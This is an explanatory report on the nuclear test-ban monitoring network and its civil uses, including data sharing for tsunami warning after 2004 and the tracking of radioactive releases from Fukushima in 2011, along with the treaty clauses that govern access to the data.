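# Civil and scientific uses of nuclear test-ban monitoring data, and whether they win political support

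## The test-ban monitoring network and the rules on using its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions for any purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. It has never entered into force, but the worldwide network of detectors built to verify it is running. The network records earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, whales, meteors and reactor accidents, as well as the occasional nuclear test. Governments and scientists have found uses for these recordings that are unrelated to nuclear weapons. It is harder to tell whether these uses win the treaty political support than whether they work.

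### A treaty in waiting

Under Article I of the CTBT, each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and not to cause or encourage one by anyone else. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers continued testing underground, according to *30 years later* (2026), a retrospective by IPPNW, the international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. The CTBT also bans underground tests, and it allows no nuclear explosion, however small.

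The condition for entry into force is unusually strict. Under CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the official text, all 44 states listed in Annex 2 must ratify. The list consists of the states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, took part in its 1996 session, and had a power or research reactor on the lists of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any one of these states can therefore prevent the treaty from entering into force, and nine are doing so. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force (Russia withdrew its own in 2023), while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

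Outside that group the treaty is close to universal. By the end of 2025, 187 states had signed it, and Tonga became the 179th to ratify it on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the ban is under strain. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, and President Trump accused Russia and China of having already tested, which both countries deny.

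The test-ban treaty is not in force, but its monitoring system already operates because Article IV, paragraph 1, requires the verification system to be up to its task on the day the treaty takes effect. Nobody can build hundreds of stations in the 180 days between the last ratification and that date, so in November 1996 the signatories created a Preparatory Commission in Vienna. It is usually called the CTBTO, although the treaty reserves that name for the permanent organisation meant to replace it. The founding resolution puts the Commission in charge of the "provisional operation as necessary" of the network and its data centre (paragraph 14). It also keeps the Commission in existence until the treaty's members have held their first conference (paragraph 21). They cannot hold that conference until the treaty is in force, so the temporary Commission has no fixed end date. Its technical staff,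 the Secretariat, started work in March 1997 and numbered 325 at the end of 2025.

### Four kinds of sensor

The network's formal name is the International Monitoring System (IMS). The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, using four technologies. Three detect waves in rock, water or air, which lets them locate a sudden release of energy. The fourth detects radioactive material.

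Seismic stations measure ground movement. The 50 primary stations send data continuously, and the 120 auxiliary stations send data when the data centre requests it. They mostly record earthquakes, but they can also record the impact of a large aircraft hitting the ground.

Hydroacoustic stations detect sound travelling through the ocean. Six use hydrophones (underwater microphones), and the other five use coastal seismometers to pick up the vibration ocean sound causes when it strikes land. Low-frequency sound carries so far in seawater that these eleven stations are enough to monitor the world's oceans. CTBTO's *Civil and Scientific Applications* describes sounds the stations record incidentally, including ice shelves breaking and whale calls, which in 2021 led researchers to a previously unknown colony of pygmy blue whales.

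Infrasound stations detect atmospheric sound too low for people to hear. Volcanoes, meteors and exploding aircraft all produce it. When a meteor blew up over the Urals in February 2013, 20 of these stations detected the blast, including one in Antarctica, 15,000 kilometres away.

Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive forms of elements. All 80 are meant to catch particles, and 40 are also meant to measure noble gases such as xenon-133, which can seep out of an underground test when particles stay trapped. A large chemical blast also shakes the ground, so only radioactive debris can prove that an explosion was nuclear. But reactors emit some of the same substances, both in accidents and in normal operation. The filters also collect natural isotopes, and scientists have used measurements of one, beryllium-7, to predict the onset of the Indian monsoon.

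Verification staff need to understand much of the data that interests volcanologists and nuclear safety agencies. A network sensitive enough to catch a small hidden test also records other events of similar size, and analysts have to recognise those events to rule them out. The treaty's Protocol requires the data centre to highlight and screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear (Part I, paragraph 18(b)). Since 2008 the CTBTO has also run a programme, with European Union money, to map the changing background of radioactive xenon against which it would have to detect a test.

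At the end of 2025 the network stood at 293 certified stations, meaning stations that had met the technical requirements for joining it.

| Network | Stations planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Total | 321 | 293 |

Eight more stations were in place without certification, and work on 13 had not started. The year's only new certification went to an infrasound station in China, which has not ratified the treaty. Certified stations are not always fully working. The hydroacoustic row shows every station certified, but in 2026 the northern half of the station at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean was waiting for a ship to repair its undersea cable. Much of the equipment is old, and during 2025 the Secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for stations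 that had stopped serving their purpose or were close to doing so.

### From the station to the capital

The host state owns and operates each station, under the Secretariat's authority. Stations send raw data in near real time to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna by satellite, cellular, internet or land link. Software detects signals and groups them into events, and human analysts correct the results and issue a reviewed bulletin. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the automatic results that analysts start from. The IDC sends governments both the raw data and its own products. Total traffic averaged 36 gigabytes a day in 2025.

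Under paragraph 18 of the Protocol, each state judges the nature of an event for itself, and the IDC does not announce that a state has tested a bomb. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account of the negotiations by the disarmament institute Acronym, describes how much interpretation the centre should offer as one of the main disputes. The settlement also shapes the civil uses of the data. The centre in Vienna supplies measurements and technical analysis, and others must decide whether to evacuate a coast or send out a search ship.

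Many signatories have had the right to access the monitoring data but lacked the means to read it, so in 2022 the CTBTO started an initiative to give every signatory a working national data centre. Since then, 17 states have set up or revived a centre, and 13 have created or reactivated the secure accounts through which they obtain data.

### The clauses on other uses

A few clauses in Article II, Article IV and the Protocol bear on using the data for tsunamis, accidents or science, and they are in tension with one another. The treaty has no chapter on these uses. Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) reprints the articles with their paragraph numbers.

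The strongest language concerns equality among states. Paragraph 20 of Part I of the Protocol requires the IDC to give members "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all IMS data, raw or processed. Standard products and most services are free. Article IV repeats the point in paragraphs 14(e), 14(f) and 18. These provisions don't require a state to explain why it wants the data.

Two further paragraphs of Article IV concern uses other than verification. Paragraph 10 provides that the treaty "shall not be interpreted as restricting the international exchange of data for scientific purposes". This rules out reading the treaty as a restriction on scientific exchange, but it gives scientists no right to the data. In paragraph 12, members undertake to promote exchange of the monitoring technologies, partly so that all of them can "benefit from the application of such technologies for peaceful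 purposes". This undertaking does not cover data, and it obliges states only to promote cooperation among themselves.

The treaty also restricts verification and the use of information. Verification activities must stay within the treaty's subject matter (Article IV, paragraph 2). The organisation must take every precaution to protect what it learns about civil and military activities (Article II, paragraph 6). Article IV, paragraph 8, extends that protection to anything obtained during verification. A state that receives data in confidence may use them "exclusively in connection with its rights and obligations under this Treaty" (Article II, paragraph 7).

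A strict reading of that last rule could stop most civil uses, because paragraph 14(e) of Article IV makes each state's use of IMS data subject to it. On a looser reading, the rule covers only items that the organisation has marked as confidential, which do not include seismic records of earthquakes. The looser reading seems better, since paragraph 10 would otherwise have little effect. But the loss of a submarine, an explosion at a missile range and a leak from a reactor are all "civil and military activities", so the confidentiality clauses are most restrictive in the cases where outsiders most want the data.

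During the test-ban negotiations, the United States insisted that states be free to use their own satellites and intelligence as evidence of a test. China and Pakistan objected that only a few countries have such means, and pressed for an international system that would give every state equal access to its information. But both also wanted high barriers to on-site inspections, as did India, Russia and Israel, because they feared that inspectors would spy on military facilities. Wanting equal access to data but few intrusive inspections is a coherent position for a state with military secrets to protect and few satellites of its own.

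Acronym quotes China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, arguing in March 1996 that no arms control treaty should hinder science and technology for peaceful purposes. Sha was defending the use of nuclear explosions for excavation and mining, so the speech doesn't prove that China wanted paragraph 12, though the principle is much the same. Non-military benefits in general fared poorly. Cuba fought hard for a mention of environmental damage from testing, and France long resisted, reportedly for fear of lawsuits. The preamble ended up with one line noting "views expressed" that the treaty could help to protect the environment.

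Because the treaty text contains so little on this, the member states had to give outside users access through separate decisions. In November 2000 they allowed the Secretariat to give data to organisations for research connected with developing the system, as Mindaoudou Souley, a CTBTO official, recounted in *Scientific Applications of IMS Data* (2021). Tsunami warning centres gained access after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004, and a contract scheme for researchers followed in 2011. Each step needed the consent of governments but no amendment to the treaty.

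### Signature is enough

The treaty grants data rights to "States Parties", which can exercise them once it is in force. Until then, the IDC distributes its data and bulletins to every member of the Preparatory Commission, which includes all States Signatories (states that have signed the treaty, whether or not they have ratified it).

Ratifying the treaty gives a state no additional data. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel already have access to all the monitoring data and would keep it without ratifying. The data's civil benefits can therefore reward a state for signing, but they offer no direct reward for ratifying. Of the nine states that block entry into force, only India, North Korea and Pakistan could still gain access by signing, and none of them has done so in three decades.

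Civil uses might still win political support less directly. The argument is that a verification body keeps more support if its data also serve everyday needs. Nuclear tests are rare, so in a quiet year a finance ministry pays its contribution to the organization in Vienna and sees no visible return. A tsunami warning or a located wreck is a return that anybody can understand, and it creates users in weather services, universities and civil protection agencies who might speak up for the system. But those users seldom decide on treaties or budgets, and a government that receives the data regardless has little reason to do more than use them. Some data may also embarrass the states that the body depends on.

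"Political payoff" here means support that civil and scientific uses actually bring to the verification body, and it can take four forms:

- **Membership:** a state signs or ratifies.
- **Money:** it pays its assessed contribution, the yearly share of the budget that the CTBTO asks of each signatory, or gives something on top.
- **Hosting:** it accepts a station and keeps it running. Auxiliary seismic stations are a telling case, since the host must bear their ordinary running costs.
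- **Protection:** it defends the body when others want to cut its funds or its powers.

Political support counts in each case only if it came from the civil uses, and timing alone cannot establish that. For example, the January 2022 eruption of Tonga's volcano Hunga Tonga-Hunga Ha'apai was the largest event the infrasound network had ever recorded, and Tonga ratified the treaty four and a half years later. But the country's ambassador, Viliami Va'inga Tōnē, cited the pain that nuclear testing had caused in the Pacific as the reason for ratifying.

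## Tsunami warning: sending seismic data to national warning centres

Roblin and Kalinowski (2015), in *Transmission of Raw Waveform Data*, call tsunami warning the most widespread and publicised civil use of IMS data. It was also the first use for which governments allowed current data to be shared with anyone besides themselves. If any civil use wins support for the treaty, this one should, because coastal states have an obvious interest in the service and pay nothing extra for it.

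### December 2004

Shortly before 01:00 UTC on 26 December 2004, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake ruptured the seabed off northern Sumatra. The resulting tsunami killed about 227,000 people in 14 countries. Only about 130 IMS stations were sending data at the time, but 78 of them recorded the earthquake within minutes, according to CTBTO's *Northern Sumatra Earthquake and the Subsequent Tsunami on 26 December 2004* (2005). The data centre in Vienna included the earthquake in an automatic list of events, which it sent to governments about two hours later, on its normal schedule. By then the waves had struck Sumatra and were reaching Thailand and Sri Lanka.

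Some governments, including those of Indonesia and Thailand, had the signals much sooner because they subscribed to the raw recordings. But the recordings were not enough for a tsunami warning. The centre's software could not work out how the fault had moved, which largely determines whether an earthquake lifts the sea. And nobody had set up the people and sirens needed to pass an alarm from seismologists to people on the beach. In an article published by CTBTO (2005), the Japan Meteorological Agency's head of earthquake and tsunami observation noted that many institutions had recorded the earthquake, and blamed the failure on the lack of a coherent warning system in the region.

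India, one of the countries worst hit by the 2004 tsunami, could not receive IMS data because it had not signed the treaty. If access to warning data could persuade any state to join the treaty, India was the most likely candidate, but it built its own tsunami warning centre instead.

### From a trial to a standing rule

Before the disaster, governments had spent years discussing humanitarian and scientific uses of the data but had agreed on little. Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* describes one earlier concession, a 2002 decision to release seismic data, but only old recordings, to the International Seismological Centre, a non-governmental body in Britain.

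On 4 March 2005, less than ten weeks after the tsunami, a special session of the Preparatory Commission authorised the Secretariat to run tests with warning organisations that UNESCO recognised and that asked for data. The member states set the condition that the work "must not divert or change the task" of preparing the verification system (decision text in CTBTO, 2005).

Some governments argued that because the treaty obliges the Secretariat to give data to states, nobody else could have them. The United States and others replied that the treaty contains no such ban. China and Israel, which had usually been strict about confidentiality, did not object this time. Other members feared that the CTBTO would gradually become a disaster-warning agency while the treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed.

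The objection that matters most for the politics of civil uses came from Brazil and Argentina, which both supported the treaty. They argued that if the United States could get continuous data without ratifying, it would have less reason to do so. But the American government already received the raw data as a signatory, so refusing the service would mainly have hurt the people whom tsunami centres protect. A Western diplomat told the Arms Control Association that this was "the wrong issue to play politics with", and most members agreed.

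Money was a smaller obstacle. A confidential Secretariat paper put the minimum cost of supplying raw data from some stations at $250,000 a year, not counting any extra staff or hardware. That was about 0.25 per cent of the CTBTO's $105 million budget for 2005.

Japan's agency began to receive data on a trial basis on 7 June 2005, and CTBTO soon sent data to centres in Hawaii and Malaysia too. CTBTO (2006) reported, without giving figures, that the centres had confirmed that the data helped them to identify dangerous earthquakes and to warn faster. In November 2006, five weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Commission replaced the trial with a standing rule (CTBTO, 2006). Japan signed the first agreement under it on 11 August 2008. Its ambassador, Yukiya Amano, said that Japan would get "more accurate and more rapid information" (AFP, *Japan signs deal on tsunami warning data*,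 2008).

The CTBTO's agreement with UNESCO came only on 3 February 2010. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission coordinates tsunami warning among governments and decides which national centres count as official, a role that dates from the 2005 and 2006 decisions. *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2010) mostly covers consultation, shared training and data formats, although Roblin and Kalinowski describe it as providing for the supply of data. Each side pays its own costs, and either can leave on 30 days' notice. Both also promise to seek "appropriate international visibility" for their part in tsunami warning, so the CTBTO evidently hoped to gain public credit as well as make coasts safer.

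### What a warning centre gets

A centre needs UNESCO's approval before it can apply. It then fills in the request forms attached to CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007), choosing the stations and, optionally, the individual channels it wants. For primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations, the Secretariat can conclude the agreement if the Commission approves. For auxiliary seismic stations, the host state has a veto. It can consent in advance to all requests or decide case by case when each centre writes to it.

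Once the feed is running, software in Vienna forwards a copy of each station's signal to the warning centre. During the Chilean earthquake of February 2010, data from about 20 stations went out to the Pacific centres less than a minute after reaching Vienna, according to a CTBTO specialist. For the link from Vienna to the warning centre, the request form recommends an encrypted connection over the public internet.

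The standing rule covers only recordings, so the warning centre has to locate the earthquake and judge the tsunami danger itself. Each country issues its own public warning.

The conditions protect the CTBTO more than the user. It supplies the data "as is", takes no responsibility for their quality or timeliness, and gives priority to verification. According to the text, it also does not staff its operations around the clock. The centre pays nothing, but it may use the data only for tsunami warning and may not pass them on. It needs written permission to include them in recognisable form in shared scientific work.

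An agreement ends when the treaty enters into force, unless the first conference of members chooses to continue it. It also ends immediately if UNESCO withdraws its approval of the warning centre. UNESCO, which the United States has decided to leave, could therefore end the agreements covering the data feeds to Hawaii and Alaska.

Signatories already have a right to the recordings. The agreement adds a direct data link to the people on duty and permission to use the data for warnings. This matters most where the national data centre and the tsunami centre belong to different ministries. But in most countries one agency does both jobs, according to UNESCO staff members Necmioglu, Aliaga and colleagues in *The 15th anniversary of the “Tsunami Agreement” between UNESCO and CTBTO*.

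Warnings can be shared more freely than the data behind them. The confidentiality clause expressly allows a centre to issue alerts that draw on IMS recordings, and the centres in Hawaii and Japan send alerts to many other countries. A state can therefore benefit from IMS data without having an agreement, or even signing the treaty. This is good for its coastal population, but it gives the state less reason to join for the sake of the data.

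### Who has signed

By mid-2026, 23 centres in 22 countries had agreements, according to CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*. Growth has been slow and steady.

| Date | Centres | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 15 | 14 |
| June 2022 | 19 | 18 |
| February 2024 | 21 | 20 |
| September 2025 | 22 | 21 |
| December 2025 | 23 | 22 |

The 2014 figure from Roblin and Kalinowski counts arrangements that were under way, including one with Spain, which did not sign until June 2022 (CTBTO, 2022). Venezuela signed in February 2024 (CTBTO, 2024).

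Two countries joined in 2025. Cuba signed on 16 September, four years after signing and ratifying the treaty. It had already received equipment for its national data centre through a CTBTO pilot project, and its specialists regularly attend CTBTO courses, according to CTBTO (2025). Peru signed on 5 December on behalf of a navy-run warning centre, CTBTO (2025) reported, and was still the latest signatory in mid-2026. In 2025, Necmioglu and colleagues named Viet Nam as another likely signatory.

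The number of stations that supply data has grown faster than the number of users. Close to 40 stations sent data to the warning centres in early 2010. CTBTO now reports 164, nearly all the seismic and hydroacoustic stations in operation.

The states with agreements to receive the data include Japan, Indonesia, Chile and the United States, which all face serious tsunami risk. Russia also has an agreement. It and the United States are among the nine states blocking the treaty's entry into force. China, Mexico, Ecuador and New Zealand are signatories with Pacific coasts but have no agreement. Only about one signatory in eight has one. Many of the others have little or no exposed coast, or rely on regional centres, so the low share doesn't prove that governments find the data useless. But it does limit how many governments the CTBTO can hope to win over by sharing data for tsunami warnings.

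### From a seismic wave to an alert

The fastest wave from an earthquake, the P wave, is a pulse of compression that travels through the upper mantle at roughly 8 kilometres per second. When it reaches the nearest stations, it triggers an alarm and a page to the duty staff.

The centre locates the earthquake by comparing arrival times at different stations. It must solve for four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and the time the rupture began), so it needs at least four arrivals, and more for a reliable answer. The spacing of stations therefore limits how quickly it can locate the earthquake. If the 170 planned IMS seismic stations were evenly spread over the globe, each would cover about 3 million square kilometres and neighbours would be about 1,700 kilometres apart. A P wave takes about three and a half minutes to travel that distance, and a faster data link cannot shorten this part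 of the delay.

Size is harder than location. What counts is the seismic moment, M₀ = μAD, where μ is the stiffness of the rock, A the area of fault that slipped and D the average slip. The moment magnitude compresses this into a familiar scale:

M_w = ⅔ (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1), with M₀ in newton-metres.

Each step in magnitude multiplies the seismic moment by about 32. A very large earthquake can take several minutes to finish rupturing, and instruments that record only rapid shaking miss much of its slow movement. Broadband seismometers also record the slow waves, which is why the Japanese official writing for CTBTO in 2005 valued the IMS stations. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *PTWC Operations, Systems and Procedures Manual* lists several ways of estimating magnitude. One of them, Mwp, gives an early estimate because it uses the P wave, which arrives before the surface waves used by others.

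*A Not Too Technical Introduction To PTWC Operations* (Weinstein, 2024) describes what the centre in Hawaii does next. Staff compare the earthquake with preset criteria and issue a first message. They then refine the seismic analysis, check sea-level readings for the wave itself, and revise the message until the threat has passed. The first message depends on seismic data, so IMS recordings can help most at this stage. Later messages depend increasingly on sea-level gauges, most of which are unconnected to the test-ban treaty.

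### Listening for the wave

IMS hydrophones might provide information that seismometers lack. An earthquake's underwater sound comes from the whole length of the rupture, so it can reveal how much of the fault broke, as Necmioglu and colleagues explain. The sound travels at about 1.5 kilometres per second, more than seven times as fast as a tsunami in deep ocean. At a distance of 1,500 kilometres, the P wave arrives after a little over three minutes, the underwater sound after about 17 minutes and the tsunami after about two hours. The sound would therefore help a centre correct a poor first estimate of the earthquake's size well before the tsunami reached a distant shore.

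A hydrophone can also detect the tsunami itself, because a passing wave changes the water pressure at the sensor. According to *Nuke test detectors might warn of tsunami* (2005), Jeffrey Hanson and Roger Bowman, two researchers in San Diego, found such changes in recordings of the 2004 tsunami from hydrophones near Diego Garcia and off Cape Leeuwin in Australia. In March 2011 the station at Wake Island helped to track the Japanese tsunami across the Pacific, as CTBTO (2024) reports.

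These results are promising, but the network has only six hydrophone stations, and many dangerous faults lie thousands of kilometres from the nearest one. Matsumoto, Zampolli and colleagues (2020) examined the recordings with natural disasters in mind in *Contribution of the hydroacoustic hydrophone stations of the International Monitoring System*. CTBTO's *Seismic shift* (2024) still describes the use of underwater sound in tsunami warning as a subject of research.

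The 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption caused a tsunami without a great earthquake, so the usual seismic criteria were a poor guide. Infrasound stations recorded the eruption clearly, but the 2007 standard agreement covers only seismic and hydroacoustic data. Necmioglu and colleagues argue that the UNESCO agreement is broad enough to let warning agencies that monitor volcanoes receive infrasound data as well.

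### Are the data three minutes faster?

The CTBTO still claims that its data are up to three minutes faster than data from other sources, but it has narrowed the comparison. After the Chilean earthquake of 2010, it called its data the speediest and most reliable and compared them with "other data". A year later it compared them with "most data from other sources", and *Tsunami Early Warning* now says "some other sources". None of these statements identifies the other sources or gives a measurement, and three minutes is the best case.

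The weaker claim that centres can warn faster with IMS data has independent support. The centres in the 2005–06 trial said so, and they were in a position to know. But they were testing a free service they wanted to keep, and the public record of what they said comes from the CTBTO.

Three minutes would be worth having. A tsunami is so long compared with the depth of the ocean that its speed depends only on gravity, g, and the depth of the water, h:

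v = √(gh)

With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, the formula gives these results.

| Water depth | Speed | Distance covered in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 198 m/s (713 km/h) | 35.7 km |
| 50 m | 22 m/s (80 km/h) | 4.0 km |

The Chilean tsunami allows a rough check. An IMS shore station on the Juan Fernández Islands, about 600 kilometres from the epicentre, stopped transmitting 50 minutes after the earthquake, and the CTBTO later learned that the wave had destroyed it. The distance and time imply a wave speed of about 200 metres per second, close to the speed expected in water 4,000 metres deep.

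The value of three extra minutes of warning depends on how long people have before the wave arrives. The 1960 tsunami from Chile took about 23 hours to reach Japan, so three minutes would have made little difference there. On a coast where the first wave arrives in 20 minutes, three minutes is 15% of the available time. A person walking briskly covers about 270 metres in that time, which may be enough to reach high ground or the upper floors of a strong building.

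But a coast that close to the earthquake needs a dense local network, and IMS stations are spread thinly around the world. IMS data are therefore least likely to produce the claimed gain where it would be most valuable. The exceptions would be exposed countries with few seismometers of their own, for which even a sparse network may be a real improvement.

The claim would not be difficult to test. A warning centre could log when each station's data arrived during a large earthquake, then rerun its analysis without the IMS feed and see how much later it would have reached the same decision. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in July 2025 offered a good opportunity, since Russia, Japan and the United States all had agreements by then. The test would have to compare decisions as well as arrival times, because even if data from an extra station arrive three minutes early, they may not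 advance the warning if the centre already has enough data from elsewhere.

### Chile in 2010 and Japan in 2011

The Chilean earthquake struck 24 days after the CTBTO and UNESCO signed their agreement. The centre in Hawaii issued its first warning 12 minutes after the shock. If IMS data really saved it three minutes, the warning would have taken 15 minutes without them. In a direct appeal for political support, Tibor Tóth, then head of the CTBTO, called the tragedy "another reminder of the relevance of our investment".

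*27 February 2010 Chile Earthquake and Tsunami Event* (Aliaga, Yamamoto and Mosquera, 2010), UNESCO's assessment, surveyed the countries in the Pacific warning system and received answers from 19 national contacts. All of them had received the first bulletin from Hawaii, and fourteen countries issued warnings. The tsunami killed more than 156 people near the epicentre, but no deaths were reported far from it. The assessment recommends more sea-level gauges close to dangerous faults, with backup sensors and transmission routes, because the earthquake or the wave may destroy the nearest ones. Its executive summary does not mention IMS data. This is weak evidence against the data's usefulness, since the survey asked how countries had received and handled warnings, not where the seismic data came from. But the assessment suggests that the most urgent need was for sea-level measurements near the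 fault, which the IMS could not provide.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Tohoku in north-eastern Japan, and its tsunami caused the Fukushima reactor accident. CTBTO reported that about 20 stations sent data directly to seven warning centres around the Pacific, including those in Japan and Hawaii, and that the data helped the centres quickly alert Japan's neighbours and the wider region. The claim is plausible for distant coasts, which had hours to prepare.

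For the Japanese coast, the Japan Meteorological Agency relied on its own dense network and issued a warning three minutes after the earthquake, when few IMS stations could have contributed. The agency was fast enough, but it badly underestimated the earthquake. Its first magnitude was 7.9, which on the moment scale is about 45 times smaller than 9.0, so its first forecasts of wave height were too low. The shaking had also driven most of Japan's own broadband seismometers off scale, and the agency needed recordings from farther away to correct the magnitude. A global network of broadband stations can supply such recordings, but the CTBTO's account of Tohoku mentions only speed and reliability.

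### Alongside the open networks

Tsunami warning centres had seismic data before the CTBTO offered them any. The Pacific centre in Hawaii relies mainly on the Global Seismographic Network, whose recordings anyone can use, and on a growing number of regional networks. Some stations belong to both the global network and the IMS. For a centre with good access to other networks, the IMS therefore adds to an already large supply of data.

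The CTBTO says its data are more dependable. The Japanese official argued in 2005 that existing networks were uneven and sent their data over an unreliable internet, while the IMS had evenly spread stations, trained operators and dedicated communication links. Even coverage is still a good argument, particularly for remote islands and regions with few other instruments. The objection to the internet is weaker now, because connections have improved since 2005 and the CTBTO itself recommends using the internet to send data from Vienna to the warning centre.

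A better argument is that a second source guards against the failure of the first. Seismic networks depend on budgets and contracts, which can lapse. The US weather service, for example, receives data from the Alaska Earthquake Center under a new agreement that took effect on 1 March 2026 (PreventionWeb, 2026). A centre that also receives IMS data is less vulnerable if such an agreement fails. But the IMS feed isn't guaranteed either. The standard agreement makes it depend on the CTBTO's available funds, and the damaged half of the Diego Garcia station shows how long a repair at sea can take.

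Other technologies may matter more in the long run. The Pacific warning system's Task Team Integrated Sensor Networks is studying deep-ocean pressure gauges, seabed cables fitted with sensors, and satellite positioning that shows how far the ground has moved. These instruments measure the wave or the displacement that caused it, while seismometers only provide data that help to infer them. As more warning centres get these instruments, an additional seismic feed will probably be less useful to those centres.

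Necmioglu and colleagues argue that using IMS data for tsunami warnings also helps to sustain the IMS where one agency runs both the national data centre and the tsunami service. This could plausibly build political support, because a seismological agency that uses the data every day has a practical reason to keep its IMS station working and to defend the cost at home, whatever its foreign ministry thinks of the treaty. That reason is weaker if the agency would lose little without the data, which might be true of a centre with plenty of other data.

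## Fukushima, 2011: following a radioactive cloud around the world

The tsunami of March 2011 reached the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant about 50 minutes after the earthquake and knocked out almost all its power. Three reactor cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and radioactive gas and dust escaped into the air. The IMS radionuclide stations, built to find bomb debris, followed this material around the world for three months. But the 2006 rule on tsunami warning covered only seismic and hydroacoustic data, so the CTBTO had no agreed way to pass radioactivity readings to anyone except its member states.

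### Filters, charcoal and gamma rays

A station that looks for radioactive particles needs three days to process each sample. Stoehlker, Nikkinen and Gheddou (2011) of the CTBTO describe the cycle in *Detection of Radionuclides Emitted During the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. For 24 hours, a pump draws air through a fibre filter at 900 to 1,000 cubic metres an hour. The filter then rests for 24 hours while the short-lived decay products of natural radon, which would mask a faint signal, die away. A germanium detector then measures gamma rays from the filter for another 24 hours. During this last stage, the station sends preliminary results to Vienna every two hours, so the first information arrives about 50 hours after sampling begins.

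Each radionuclide emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. Caesium-137, for example, produces a peak at 661.7 kiloelectronvolts and iodine-131 one at 364.5. The height of a peak above the background shows how much of the substance is on the filter, measured in becquerels (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). The stations can detect caesium-137 at a few millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre. At one millionth, an average of one caesium atom decays in a cubic metre of air every eleven and a half days.

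Xenon passes through a filter, so separate equipment traps it on activated charcoal, purifies it and measures its radiation. Each sample is collected over 12 or 24 hours, and the result is ready 31 to 48 hours after collection starts. In March 2011, 63 particle stations were in place, and 24 xenon systems were sending data.

This equipment suits test monitoring better than radiation protection. Much of the iodine from a reactor accident travels as a gas, which the filters don't capture. European laboratories with charcoal traps found that gas made up about 77% of the iodine-131 reaching them from Fukushima, so the true concentration was more than four times the filter reading. That difference matters when calculating a radiation dose.

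The filters were much better at showing the type of source. Caesium-134 forms when stable caesium-133 absorbs a neutron. This takes a long-running chain reaction, so a bomb makes almost none of it, as *Measurement of airborne fission products in Chapel Hill, NC, USA* (2011) explains. At Takasaki, the Japanese station nearest the plant, the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 was close to one throughout, which pointed to a reactor.

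### The cloud's path

The CTBTO's official timeline dates the first detection to 12 March, at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres from the plant. That is probably three days too early. Stoehlker and colleagues explain that the filter exposed from 12 to 13 March was clean, and that the detector was responding to contaminated air that had leaked into the station. On the normal schedule, the station would have measured that filter on 14 and 15 March, so 12 March seems to be the date the filter began collecting air. A Finnish log published by NKS (2021), the Nordic nuclear safety research programme, shows the plume reaching Takasaki early on 15 March and the first signal appearing in a preliminary result at 02:55 UTC.

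| Date in 2011 | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Fukushima | First explosion, at about 06:30 UTC |
| 15 March | Takasaki, Japan | Plume arrives |
| 14–17 March | Eastern Russia | First detection (accounts differ) |
| 15–17 March | Western North America | First arrivals |
| 22–23 March | Iceland | Cloud reaches Europe |
| About 26 March | Northern hemisphere | All working IMS radionuclide stations have detected it |
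| Late March to mid-April | Australia, Fiji, Papua New Guinea | First detections south of the equator |

The CTBTO's timeline puts the cloud over eastern Russia on 14 March, but Stoehlker and colleagues date its arrival at the Petropavlovsk-Kamchatskiy station to 17 March. In North America, a US government laboratory at Richland, Washington, detected xenon-133 on 16 March, and the IMS station at Sacramento detected radioactive particles soon afterwards. Air from the two hemispheres mixes slowly at the equator, which delayed the cloud's spread south. The CTBTO announced the first southern detections on 13 April, although xenon had begun to reach Darwin in northern Australia by late March or early April.

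Concentrations fell steeply with distance and time. The first usable filter from Takasaki after the plume arrived finished sampling on 16 March and showed 5.6 becquerels of caesium-137 per cubic metre, more than a million times the detection limit. A day later the reading was about 350 times lower. Xenon at Richland peaked at over 40 becquerels per cubic metre, some 40,000 times its usual level, but even this was no danger to health. More than 40 IMS stations detected the release, and readings at nearly all of them were back to normal by mid-June.

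### From a release to a reading and back

Atmospheric transport modelling uses weather data to calculate how air carries material from one place to another. The CTBTO uses a program called FLEXPART, which follows huge numbers of imaginary particles as winds and turbulence move them. The relation between releases and readings can be written compactly:

y = Mx

Here x lists the amounts released at each time and height, and y lists the concentrations at the stations. Each entry in the table M shows how much one unit of release adds to one reading. A forward calculation predicts the readings from an assumed release. A backward calculation starts with one reading and finds all the places and times from which material could have reached that station. After a suspected nuclear test, analysts work backwards because they don't know where the material came from. One reading usually leaves a large area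 where the source could be, and readings from other stations help to narrow it.

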